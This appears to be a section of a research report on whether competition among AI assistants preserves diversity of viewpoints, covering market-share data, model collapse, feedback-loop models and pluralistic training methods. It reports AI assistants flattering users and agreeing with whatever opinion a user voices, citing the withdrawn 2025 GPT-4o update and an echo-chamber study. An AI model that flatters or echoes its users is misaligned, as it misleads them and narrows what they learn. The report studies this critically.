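Raman and colleagues then examined ratings from LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind, gaining about 4.8 extra points for every 10 extra points they trailed by. Some specialities survived, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing, although specialisation as a whole first grew and then declined. They conclude that competition need not make models interchangeable.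 But they measured skills such as coding and maths rather than viewpoints, and a company's model can be unusually good at fiction while taking the same position on immigration as its competitors.

Many paying customers are businesses, which pull assistants towards the middle. A bank gains almost nothing from a help desk with opinions about abortion and could lose customers over it. None of the economic models of AI competition above includes a buyer who pays to avoid disagreement. Adding one would strengthen Hotelling's pull to the centre, especially for a company that sells the same AI model to banks and to the public.

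Ordinary users exert a different pressure because they want answers they find agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. That feedback had evidently rewarded agreement, although the complaints that followed show that there is a limit to how much flattery users want. Where the public is divided, the demand for agreeable answers might support several partisan assistants, as it does newspapers. Personalisation is a cheaper way to meet that demand, because one assistant can agree with both sides in separate conversations, while a newspaper has to print the same editorial for everyone.

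Market incentives seem likely to preserve differences in skill and style, and perhaps a few openly partisan products where large groups already disagree. They give companies much less reason to offer views that hardly anyone holds yet, which are the kind that would weaken a locked-in belief.

### Checking whether difference pays

An assessor can look for these pressures by asking every major assistant the same disputed questions before and after a strong new model appears, and recording which positions each one presents. The assessor should also note which products switch to the new model. If rivals move towards its positions, or many products adopt it, competition is probably reducing the range of views. If a company's assistant moves away from its rivals' positions and gains users, the market may be rewarding different viewpoints, though the new users may have come because the assistant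 writes better code.

To apply the span condition to car-free streets, the assessor should list what each provider and each group of residents would gain or lose from the policy. The most important cases are those where every provider's interests differ from a group's in the same direction. For example, a carmaker's assistant and a taxi company's assistant might give answers that differ on parking but both favour more cars. With many models, some mixture of their answers will match a group's answers to any short survey by chance, so the assessor should fit the mixture's weights on half the questions and test them on the rest.

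People may say they want balance and then choose the assistant that agrees with them, so asking users what they want can mislead. Letting them choose between two unlabelled answers avoids this problem, but it records the same immediate reactions that misled OpenAI. Asking the same people again a few weeks later, once they know how the advice turned out, would be a better test of what they value. This would work for advice whose results they can see, such as advice about parking or deliveries, but not for a belief that nobody around them has reason to question.

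## Counting the viewpoints users actually meet

Even if companies offered a wide range of viewpoints, people would meet only those in the products they use. A few assistants account for most use, but estimates of their share vary a lot depending on what is counted.

### How concentrated use is

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts each assistant's unique users across its app and website. On this measure, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4%, with Gemini at 27.7%, Claude at 10.3% and every other assistant below 5%, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*.

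The effective number of assistants is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The three leaders contribute

0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103² ≈ 0.303

The remaining 15.6% adds at most about 0.008, depending on how many assistants share it. That puts the sum between 0.30 and 0.31 and the effective number between 3.2 and 3.3.

Other measures put ChatGPT much further ahead. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives it about 53% of visits to generative AI websites in May. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* reports that it accounted for 76.85% of clicks from chatbots to other websites in April. The newest figures count sessions, which are separate occasions when someone opens an app or website. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) compares six chatbots and finds that none of ChatGPT's rivals reached 10% of sessions.

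| What is counted | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share | Effective number of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of apps and websites | May | 46.4% | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Website visits | May | About 53% | About 2.7 |
| Clicks to other websites | April | 76.85% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| App and website sessions | September | Over 81% | About 1.5 |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows probably arises because people use ChatGPT more intensively than its rivals, although the measures also cover different sets of assistants. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that monthly use is about 215 minutes per ChatGPT user, 120 per Claude user and 100 per Gemini user. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives monthly users as 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 245 million for Claude and 662 million for Gemini. Multiplying minutes by users gives ChatGPT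 about 71% of the time spent on the three, compared with 55% of their users. Measuring by time instead of users lowers the effective number for these three assistants from 2.4 to 1.8.

User counts are better for estimating how many people could easily consult an alternative, and sessions or time are better for estimating which assistant's answers people get. ChatGPT's lead may have stopped shrinking. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) cites Similarweb data putting its share of web traffic at 56.4% in October, slightly higher than in May.

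### Allowing for similar answers

An effective number of 3.2 treats the assistants as having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold's version of the formula allows for similarity. Suppose every pair of assistants is 80% similar. Two randomly chosen answers come from the same assistant 31% of the time and from different ones 69% of the time, so their average similarity is

0.31 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 0.86

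The effective number is then 1 / 0.86, or about 1.2. If the assistants are 50% similar, it is about 1.5.

Both similarity values are illustrative. An embedding similarity of 0.8 can't be used here, because embedding scores can miss disagreement. The right value also depends on the topic, and would probably be lower for Grok and Claude on migration than on recipes.

The calculation still shows that similarity limits what adding competitors can achieve. If all assistants are 80% similar to one another, the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, even with a thousand equally popular assistants. At 50% similarity, the limit is 2. So once a market has three or four well-used assistants, making them less alike increases diversity much more than adding another similar one.

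### How many assistants one person uses

A population can use several assistants while each person uses only one. In the city where four partisan assistants each recommend a different position on car-free streets, suppose a fifth of residents ask two assistants and the rest ask one. The average resident then hears only 1.2 of the four positions.

Tracking data suggest a similar fraction. The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that about 20% of weekly ChatGPT web users also used Gemini in the same week. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that about 20% of people who use AI apps use at least two.

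Surveys give higher figures. Ipsos (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one. The percentages for the individual services add up to 85, so the average user had used about 1.7. This average doesn't show how many people used more than one. It would be 1.7 if either 70% of users had used two services and the rest one, or 35% had used three and the rest one.

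Tracking data can miss someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Copilot at the office, while survey respondents may count an AI summary they saw in a search. The true share of people who regularly use more than one assistant is therefore probably above 20%, though it depends on what counts as using one.

Small surveys of enthusiasts have found much higher figures. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 respondents had used two or more models, and *LLMartini* (2025) reports 93%. But 72% of the people in the *LLMartini* survey used language models more than five times a day, whereas only 16% of AI users in the Ipsos survey used AI nearly every day.

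People who use two assistants also don't necessarily compare their answers. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study, describes people choosing one model for logical reasoning and another for creative work. Someone who divides tasks this way still gets only one answer to each question. Among 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some were trying other models to find a replacement.

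Some people use more than one model for the same kind of task. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 70% of respondents used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement, and 60% used Gemini. At least 30% must therefore have used both, although perhaps for different questions.

The overlap is also lopsided. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis of web traffic in 37 countries, finds that people who use smaller chatbots almost always also use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but the reverse is much less common. Greider's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out*, a sponsored article by Sensor Tower, reports that only 6.4% of ChatGPT app users also have Claude on their phones. An unusual assistant's views therefore mostly reach people who also use a common one, and most users of the common one never hear them.

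### Different leaders in different countries

Worldwide shares can make the choice in any one country look wider than it is. If everyone in one country used one assistant and everyone in an equally large country used another, the worldwide effective number would be 2, but each person would meet only one assistant.

Which AI assistants people use depends partly on where they live. ChatGPT leads in the United States, India, Brazil, Japan, Britain and Germany, according to The Decoder. In China the leaders are Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and Kimi. DeepSeek and two local assistants, GigaChat and Alice, split the Russian market. Yandex's browser, which includes Alice, reached 71 million monthly users after sanctions left a gap for local products. DeepSeek is the only assistant with large audiences in China, Russia and the United States.

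These national markets could preserve different viewpoints worldwide, and a belief entrenched by one country's assistants might survive challenge there but not elsewhere. But national markets add little diversity for a user in Shanghai, whose main choices all come from companies that must follow the same content rules.

Within the United States, by contrast, political groups mostly use the same assistants, even though they divide among cable news channels. EMI Research Solutions' *From I’ve Heard of That to I Use It* found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the assistants' overall ranking did not depend on party. This avoids one kind of echo chamber, but it also means that any slant or omission in ChatGPT reaches users in both parties.

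### Assistants that arrive by default

Many people meet an assistant without choosing it. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists where the large companies have placed theirs: Gemini in Google Search, Gmail and Android; Copilot in Windows and Microsoft's office software; and Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger.

In the Ipsos survey, 47% of Gemini's users had seen it in a summary above ordinary search results, and only 39% had gone to its website or app to ask a question. Among Copilot's users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product. Employers and schools also choose the model for many people. They paid for 10% of all adults to have Copilot subscriptions, compared with 3% each for ChatGPT and Gemini.

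Even these figures probably understate how many people read answers from built-in AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, while about half use chatbots. In the Ipsos survey, which covered a shorter period, only 21% of adults said they had used Gemini in the past week. Many people who read Google's summaries may not think of themselves as Gemini users.

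Defaults also seem to affect which chatbots people open. PYMNTS found that 73% of Android users of AI platforms used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone users. Google makes Android, so Gemini's placement on Android phones is a likely reason, but Android and iPhone buyers differ in other ways too. When Google replaced its older voice assistant with Gemini, people could start using a new model without changing their habits, as PYMNTS anticipated in *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*.

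Defaults clearly help viewpoint pluralism in one way, because someone who always asks ChatGPT may still see a Gemini summary when searching for the same subject. This benefit is limited because the same few companies control the most valuable default positions, so an assistant with an unusual viewpoint is unlikely to get one. Google could also change what a very large number of people read by changing one feature. Similarweb reports that the summaries keep spreading, while use of AI Mode, a conversational search that people have to select, has levelled off and begun to decline.

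### Many products, one model

There can also be more brands than models behind them. Pretraining is so expensive that most companies that want an AI feature pay a developer for access to an existing model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The company then adds its own name, design and system prompt. A bank's help desk, a tutoring app and a travel planner could therefore all use the same model.

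Large companies do this too. Microsoft, for example, built Copilot on OpenAI's models. If Copilot still always ran on the same model as ChatGPT, counting the two as one service would lower the effective number of services in the Ipsos figures from 4.4 to 3.1. In practice the two products could still differ somewhat, since Microsoft can write its own instructions and add other models. But a user who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be asking much the same model twice.

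One company can also put the same model in several products. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) notes that Gemini 3 powered both Google Search's AI Mode and Google's chatbot.

Businesses often buy AI models from several developers. The Decoder reports that 81% of the 100 companies in one Andreessen Horowitz survey used three or more model families. Using several protects a company if one supplier fails, but a customer who contacts its help desk probably still gets answers from one model. The figure doesn't show whether small firms, which have less money and fewer technical staff, do the same.

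Nolan (2026) points out in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that web and app statistics miss nearly all of this use. The models behind other companies' products could therefore be more or less concentrated than the assistants in the table above.

### Would users choose a different view?

People switch assistants for reasons other than quality. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose to about 200% above their average. Huang reports that many of those users appeared to move to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. This is good evidence that an alternative can protect people who object to a company's conduct. It is weaker evidence that they want to hear different opinions, because they were reacting to a contract rather than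 to ChatGPT's answers.

Users may have little reason to look for an assistant that shares their opinions if every assistant agrees with them anyway. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 for the least agreeable to 6.2 for the most.

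Fixed opinions could explain part of this result. Of the 333 statements, 199 supported the cause in question and 134 opposed it. A chatbot that consistently favoured all four causes would have agreed 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, without adapting to its users. The least agreeable chatbot was barely above that level, but the average was well above it. The models are now obsolete, and two were already small and old at the time. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, so the problem outlasted those models, but this doesn't show how common it is in current ones.

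If assistants agree with their users, a market can look diverse while each person hears very little disagreement. Suppose half of a city's residents support car-free streets, half oppose them, and every assistant agrees with whoever is asking. The answers across the city are evenly divided, so the effective number of positions is 2, but each resident hears only one, no matter how many assistants they consult. A second opinion would make people more confident without giving them new evidence, which is the double-counting problem again.

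Personalisation could strengthen this effect. The Decoder describes a Google feature called Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini with a user's Gmail, photos and YouTube. An assistant with access to someone's messages and viewing history has far more information to infer their politics from than one that sees a single question. It could instead use that information to find an argument the person hasn't heard, depending on what the developer rewards.

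### Checking what people meet, and how market shares mislead

Market shares can easily count one person several times. If 1.1 billion ChatGPT users make up 46.4% of the total, that total is about 2.4 billion, and the figures for Gemini and Claude give the same number. The total apparently adds up each assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants counts twice. If so, more than 46.4% of these people use ChatGPT. In the Ipsos survey, ChatGPT made up 36% of all the uses reported, but 62% of AI users had used it that week.

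Double counting can also make it look as if people are leaving the market leader when they aren't. Suppose ten people use only ChatGPT, and five of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, although all ten still use it. Another reason a share can fall is that the market is growing. Similarweb found that ChatGPT's web visits stayed roughly flat over the year in which its share fell from about 76% to 53%.

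Companies' own user counts should be treated with similar care. Epoch AI notes that Meta AI's reported billion monthly users may include people who triggered it once by accident. Traffic figures combine every kind of task. The OECD analysis found signs that people use Claude and Copilot mainly for work, so the two may have a smaller share of political questions than of traffic. In the Pew survey, only 13% of American adults used chatbots for news.

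An assessor should therefore start by sampling users rather than products. For car-free streets, the assessor could ask a random sample of residents to save every AI answer they see on the subject for a month, including search summaries. The assessor would then group the products by underlying model, where the companies disclose it, and count the positions each resident saw and the positions that appeared anywhere in the city. The count per resident measures how much disagreement people encounter, and the citywide count shows whether minority positions are still available to anyone who looks for them.

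Such a diary can overstate the breadth of exposure, because residents who know someone is counting may consult more assistants than usual. It can also miss answers that people barely notice. In the Pew survey, 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI search summary.

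## Whether several models slow the loss of minority ideas

A month-long diary shows how many viewpoints people meet now, but lock-in develops over years, as one generation of assistants influences the text that trains the next. The case for many models depends on the assumption that having several makes a minority view less likely to vanish over that time.

### From an answer to the next model's training text

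Suppose one in ten articles about car-free streets proposes charging drivers to enter the centre instead of banning cars. A model trained on those articles will probably suggest a charge less than one time in ten. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) found that models from three families with public training data wrote text that was less varied than that data. When people use the first model's answers to write new articles, and developers collect those articles to train the next model, that model learns from text that mentions charges less often.

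People can pass on a model's ideas without copying its words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them unaided. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, although the list of films came from ChatGPT.

Nobody knows how much new text has been through this loop. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have written or altered text on up to 74% of newly indexed web pages, but that figure is a projection.

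### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on text that its previous version had written. Rare patterns disappeared first, while average performance still looked stable, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026). Later versions wrote narrower and less accurate text, and in extreme cases nonsense.

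Chance alone can remove a rare idea. If 1% of texts contain the idea and a developer trains a model on 200 texts chosen at random, the probability that none contains it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Later versions of the model can then recover the idea only from outside data. Real training sets are large enough that chance is likely to remove only extremely rare ideas, so models' tendency to favour common answers probably matters more.

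The harshest version of the experiment threw away all the human text at each step. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed developers' published documents and concluded that developers instead reuse old data and add new text from the web. Several studies have found that keeping the human text limits the damage.

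Some experiments also exaggerate the speed of collapse. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained a small model on its own output for three rounds and measured what share of the four-word sequences in that output were unique. The share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when the software used the same random numbers for every text in every round, but only to 0.95 when the numbers changed between rounds. They found signs of the same reuse in the released data of one peer-reviewed study.

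Andrew Peterson's idea of "knowledge collapse" is about people rather than models. *Doom Researching* (2026) explains that models write text close to the centre of what they learned, people mostly encounter those central ideas, and their writing then helps train the next model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that asking a chatbot is becoming easier than using alternatives such as libraries. An idea could therefore drop out of public discussion even if archives still contain it and every model works well. Knowledge collapse is closer to lock-in than model collapse is.

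### When the loop locks in a false belief

In the double-counting example, users trusted the assistant completely. The mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues allows for partial trust and gives an exact threshold. Each of N users keeps gathering noisy evidence about some quantity. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's answer a weight of λ₂, where 1 means counting it in full. The group reaches the truth if

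Nλ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and fails to reach it if the product is any larger. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything that people learn later.

Qiu and colleagues analyse one assistant, but their theorem covers any pattern of trust, so it also applies to several assistants. Suppose there are 100 users, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.08.

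| Arrangement | Strength of the loop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 0.8 | Truth |
| Four assistants, everyone trusts all four, each learns from everyone | 3.2 | False belief |
| Four assistants, each person uses one, each learns from everyone | 0.8 | Truth |
| Four assistants, each person uses one, each learns only from its own users | 0.2 | Truth |

More assistants make the problem worse if people treat four matching answers as four independent confirmations. If people divide their trust among the four instead, the loop's strength goes back to 0.8. Extra assistants weaken the loop only when they learn from different people, which doesn't happen when developers collect the same web text. The weights are invented, and the calculation leaves out anything the assistants know from other sources.

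Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents' starting opinions came from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model read everyone's opinions and gave advice, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the adviser, so the result may be weak evidence about people.

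Their third test used nearly 838,000 real conversations from about 167,000 people who used OpenAI's models through one website over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as would be expected from the feedback loop. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two effects were statistically significant.

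This is weak evidence of lock-in, because messages show what people ask about rather than what they believe, and people may use a new version for different tasks. Every model came from OpenAI, so the data also can't show whether rival models would have helped.

### Retraining several models together

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, directly tested the effect of the number of models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text not used in training.

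A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds, depending on the model. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen started badly because each had so little text, but they improved over time. With larger models of 350 million parameters, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

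Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output, while another model's output may contain something it has lost. Dividing the text among models also means that each absorbs less bad text in later rounds, which may explain some of the benefit. Their clearest evidence that differences between models matter is that, when pairs were trained on the same text, a pair from two model families did better than two copies of one model. Adding more similar models did not prevent collapse.

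Even the most varied groups became narrower over the ten rounds. The experiment measured how well models predict ordinary Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show whether an unpopular opinion would survive. The models were probably thousands of times smaller than today's leading assistants, and no people took part.

Models that learn from one another may also lose the differences that made the exchange useful. Vu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different subjects, then retrained them for 15 rounds. Without exchange, one model had an error score of about 3 on another's subject, while the model trained on that subject scored about 2. When half of the training text came from the three models' pooled output, both scored about 2. A rare idea could spread from one model to the others in the same way, but the models would then have less to learn from one another.

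In *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), a network of language models looked up text on a shared simulated web, and their answers converged even without retraining.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, proved for several standard statistical methods that collapse depends on which models learn from which. A model can learn entirely from other models and stay accurate if their information traces back to reliable data. But if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output, both collapse. The proof assumes that all the models are meant to learn the same thing, so it applies more directly to facts than to competing values.

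All the evidence that having more models slows the loss of minority ideas comes from mathematics and small-scale simulations. In observations of real models, Wright and colleagues found that newer models make a wider range of claims, but Patel and colleagues found that competing models' creative answers were becoming more alike.

### Writing with one assistant or two

Experiments with people can test one step of the loop, in which people write with a model's help. According to Patel and colleagues, a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated stories as better and more creative when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were more like one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety in argumentative essays.

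The loss seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over to AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people's metaphors became more alike when AI helped with the ideas, but not measurably when it only refined the wording. Groups of writers with different language backgrounds produced more varied metaphors, but only when people supplied the ideas themselves.

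In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second company's model removes the effect. In their experiment, 247 people wrote two short essays alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. Another model extracted the main points of each essay, and the researchers measured how similar different writers' points were.

| Help | Average similarity of ideas |
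|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| Claude or ChatGPT | 0.748 |
| Claude and ChatGPT together | 0.737 |

The ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but with two they were about as varied as without AI. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two assistants also had different instructions, so two copies of Claude with those instructions might have worked just as well. On argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

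The single-assistant result is less encouraging for a competitive market. About half of those writers would have had Claude and the rest ChatGPT, yet the group's ideas still became more alike. Splitting people between two assistants may therefore do less to keep ideas varied than having each person use both, although people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses mathematically how this could develop over time, though for writing style rather than opinions. Suppose one writer prefers to use a phrase 20% of the time and another 80%, and each moves halfway towards an assistant that uses it 20% of the time. The writers end up at 20% and 50%. If the assistant is also repeatedly retrained on what both of them write, it settles at 50% and the writers at 35% and 65%.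 The gap between them halves from 60 points to 30 in both cases, so retraining changes where the writers end up but not how far apart they are. Personalised assistants can preserve more of the gap, because each learns partly from its own user.

### What a minority view needs to survive

Several models can preserve a minority view only if at least one of them produces it, people read it and pass it on in writing, and that writing enters later training data.

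In the congestion charge example, 10% of articles mention the charge at first. Suppose people write every new article with an assistant, developers train only on the newest articles, and every assistant mentions the charge half as often as its training text does. Then, however many assistants there are, the charge's share falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and drops below 0.1% after seven rounds.

Suppose people write 5% of the articles with an assistant that always presents the charge. The share settles at about 9.5%, because this assistant replaces what the others lose. If it only repeated the charge as often as its training text did, the idea would fade almost as quickly as before. A rival that is only less biased towards common answers therefore isn't enough to preserve the view. The view needs a source that doesn't weaken with each round, such as people who hold it for their own reasons or a developer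 who deliberately includes it.

Even when a source is committed to a minority idea, the idea can be lost at the later steps. People who use an unusual assistant may not write publicly, and developers' filters may exclude the small websites where they do. A developer that trains on a popular rival's answers will also miss whatever the rival leaves out.

People can interrupt the loop by checking things for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and other researchers of a population that could learn from an AI system. In the simulation, people benefited when they could relearn something for themselves after copying the AI had failed. Relearning helps much less with beliefs about justice or the causes of a war, because people rarely find out they copied a mistake.

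### Checking whether a view is fading

An assessor should choose several minority views in advance and track them for years. For the congestion charge, the assessor could count how often each assistant and new articles mention it, and how many residents name it when asked to list the options. If mentions decline in the assistants' answers before they decline in articles and residents' lists, the feedback loop is a plausible cause. If residents stop naming it first, the models are probably reflecting public opinion.

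To test whether rival models slow the loss of minority ideas, the assessor could randomly assign writers to use one assistant, two copies of it with different instructions, or two companies' assistants with the same two sets of instructions. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of different models from the effect of different instructions.

A view can also fade for good reasons, such as a failed trial of the charge, so the assessor should record outside events. Comparing AI-written articles with supposedly human ones can hide the loop, because the human authors may have taken their ideas from a chatbot. Automatic diversity scores can also mislead. In Liu and Han's experiments, three models became incoherent while their scores stayed high, so someone has to read a sample of the text to check whether it contains varied ideas or nonsense.

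## Measures that would add real diversity

A minority view needs a source that keeps supplying it, and companies have little market incentive to be that source. Developers, governments and users could each help, but most of the available measures have been tested only on a small scale, so it is important to know how to tell if they are failing.

### Preference data with real alternatives

Preference optimisation can teach a model only about the choices its raters were given. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater cannot show a preference for a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, investigated how often this happens.

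Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One answer was balanced, two came from opposite ends of a scale of values, and one was a Llama model's default. The main scales ran from traditional to secular values, and from economic and physical security to self-expression. They then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words.

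People in every country varied widely on both scales. The models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Some of the human variety is noise, because each person's scores came from about 14 choices and each model's from about 42 answers. But noise can't explain why all 21 models were in the same corner.

When a model wrote four candidate answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request raised this to 60%. The researchers then tried to train models towards each end of the two scales. Training on answers chosen from candidates that 21 models had written independently had little effect. Models trained on answers chosen from a varied set written by one model beat the originals in roughly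 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same AI judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but asking one model for variety clearly worked better here than asking 21 models separately.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree.

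The dataset won't help if a developer averages those disagreements into one preferred answer. It has failed if the finished model's answers cover no more positions than before, even though its raters chose many. The candidate answers also came from a model, so they can't include a view that the model didn't learn.

### Training that keeps a model's range

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop instruction tuning from narrowing a model's ideas. In pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic and content, and the model learns to write both. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to write a good answer from a given description, without changing which descriptions it tends to generate. When a user asks something, the model first generates a description from the wide range it learned in pretraining,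 then writes a polished answer to fit it.

Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much variety as conventionally tuned ones. On a story-writing test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with its base model. Prompting conventional models for variety helped but didn't close the gap.

The method has to start in pretraining, which few companies can afford, and nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a leading assistant. It also spreads the variety across many conversations, so each user may still get only one view. If rival companies restored the full range of much the same web text, each model could become more varied without differing more from the others. An assessor should check whether the answers take different positions, because stories with different characters and settings can all have the same moral.

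### Combining models from different communities

A developer could instead give each community its own model and combine them. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model commented on a question, and a large model merged the comments into one answer. With the two main large models tested, these answers covered 28% and 50% more of the values on a reference list than the best alternative method did. Telling the large model to reflect diverse values did not reliably help, and it often produced formulaic "on the one hand, on the other" answers.

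The models are now obsolete, but the design still lets a developer add a missing community by training one small model for it, without retraining the large one. Running several models for every answer is slow, however, so *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views.

As Wu and Bodhwani point out, reweighting the models cannot restore a view that is missing from all of them. The weights also depend on how the developer divides the communities. Suppose residents, shopkeepers and disabled people each have one model with equal weight. If the developer splits the shopkeepers' model into one for cafés and one for other shops and keeps the weights equal, shopkeepers' influence rises from a third to a half, even though nobody's views have changed. All six models in the experiment also started from the same Mistral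 model, so they may share its gaps.

A developer can test such a system by removing one community's model. If the final answers don't change, either that model adds nothing new or the large model isn't using its output.

### National models and what they inherit

Governments can pay for models that no company would find profitable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, says the case for building a national model is strongest in countries whose languages and dialects commercial models handle poorly. It also warns that general-purpose models may base answers on another country's laws. But *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that some national models did significantly worse than foreign models on their own country's language and culture.

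Many national models are also built on foreign ones because that is much cheaper, as Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* explains. Moon's *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (2026) reports that nearly half of the models South Korean developers had released that year used Chinese technology, mostly Alibaba's. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN announced a "100% Saudi" model, but the person who announced it then had to acknowledge that it was based on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026).

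Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's models to Qwen in 2025. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the new model was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Southeast Asian text, in addition to the 36 trillion already used to train Qwen. The regional text was therefore less than 0.3% of the total. A later version was also trained using the outputs of a larger Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026).

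Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested whether models built this way inherit political restrictions. They put 300 questions in Chinese to 17 Chinese models, four Japanese models built on Qwen and four Llama models. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to match China's content rules. Ito and Takaguchi then counted the answers that contained stock phrases of refusal or reservation. The rates were 40.7% for the Chinese models, 11.7% for the Japanese models and 5.8% for the Llama models.

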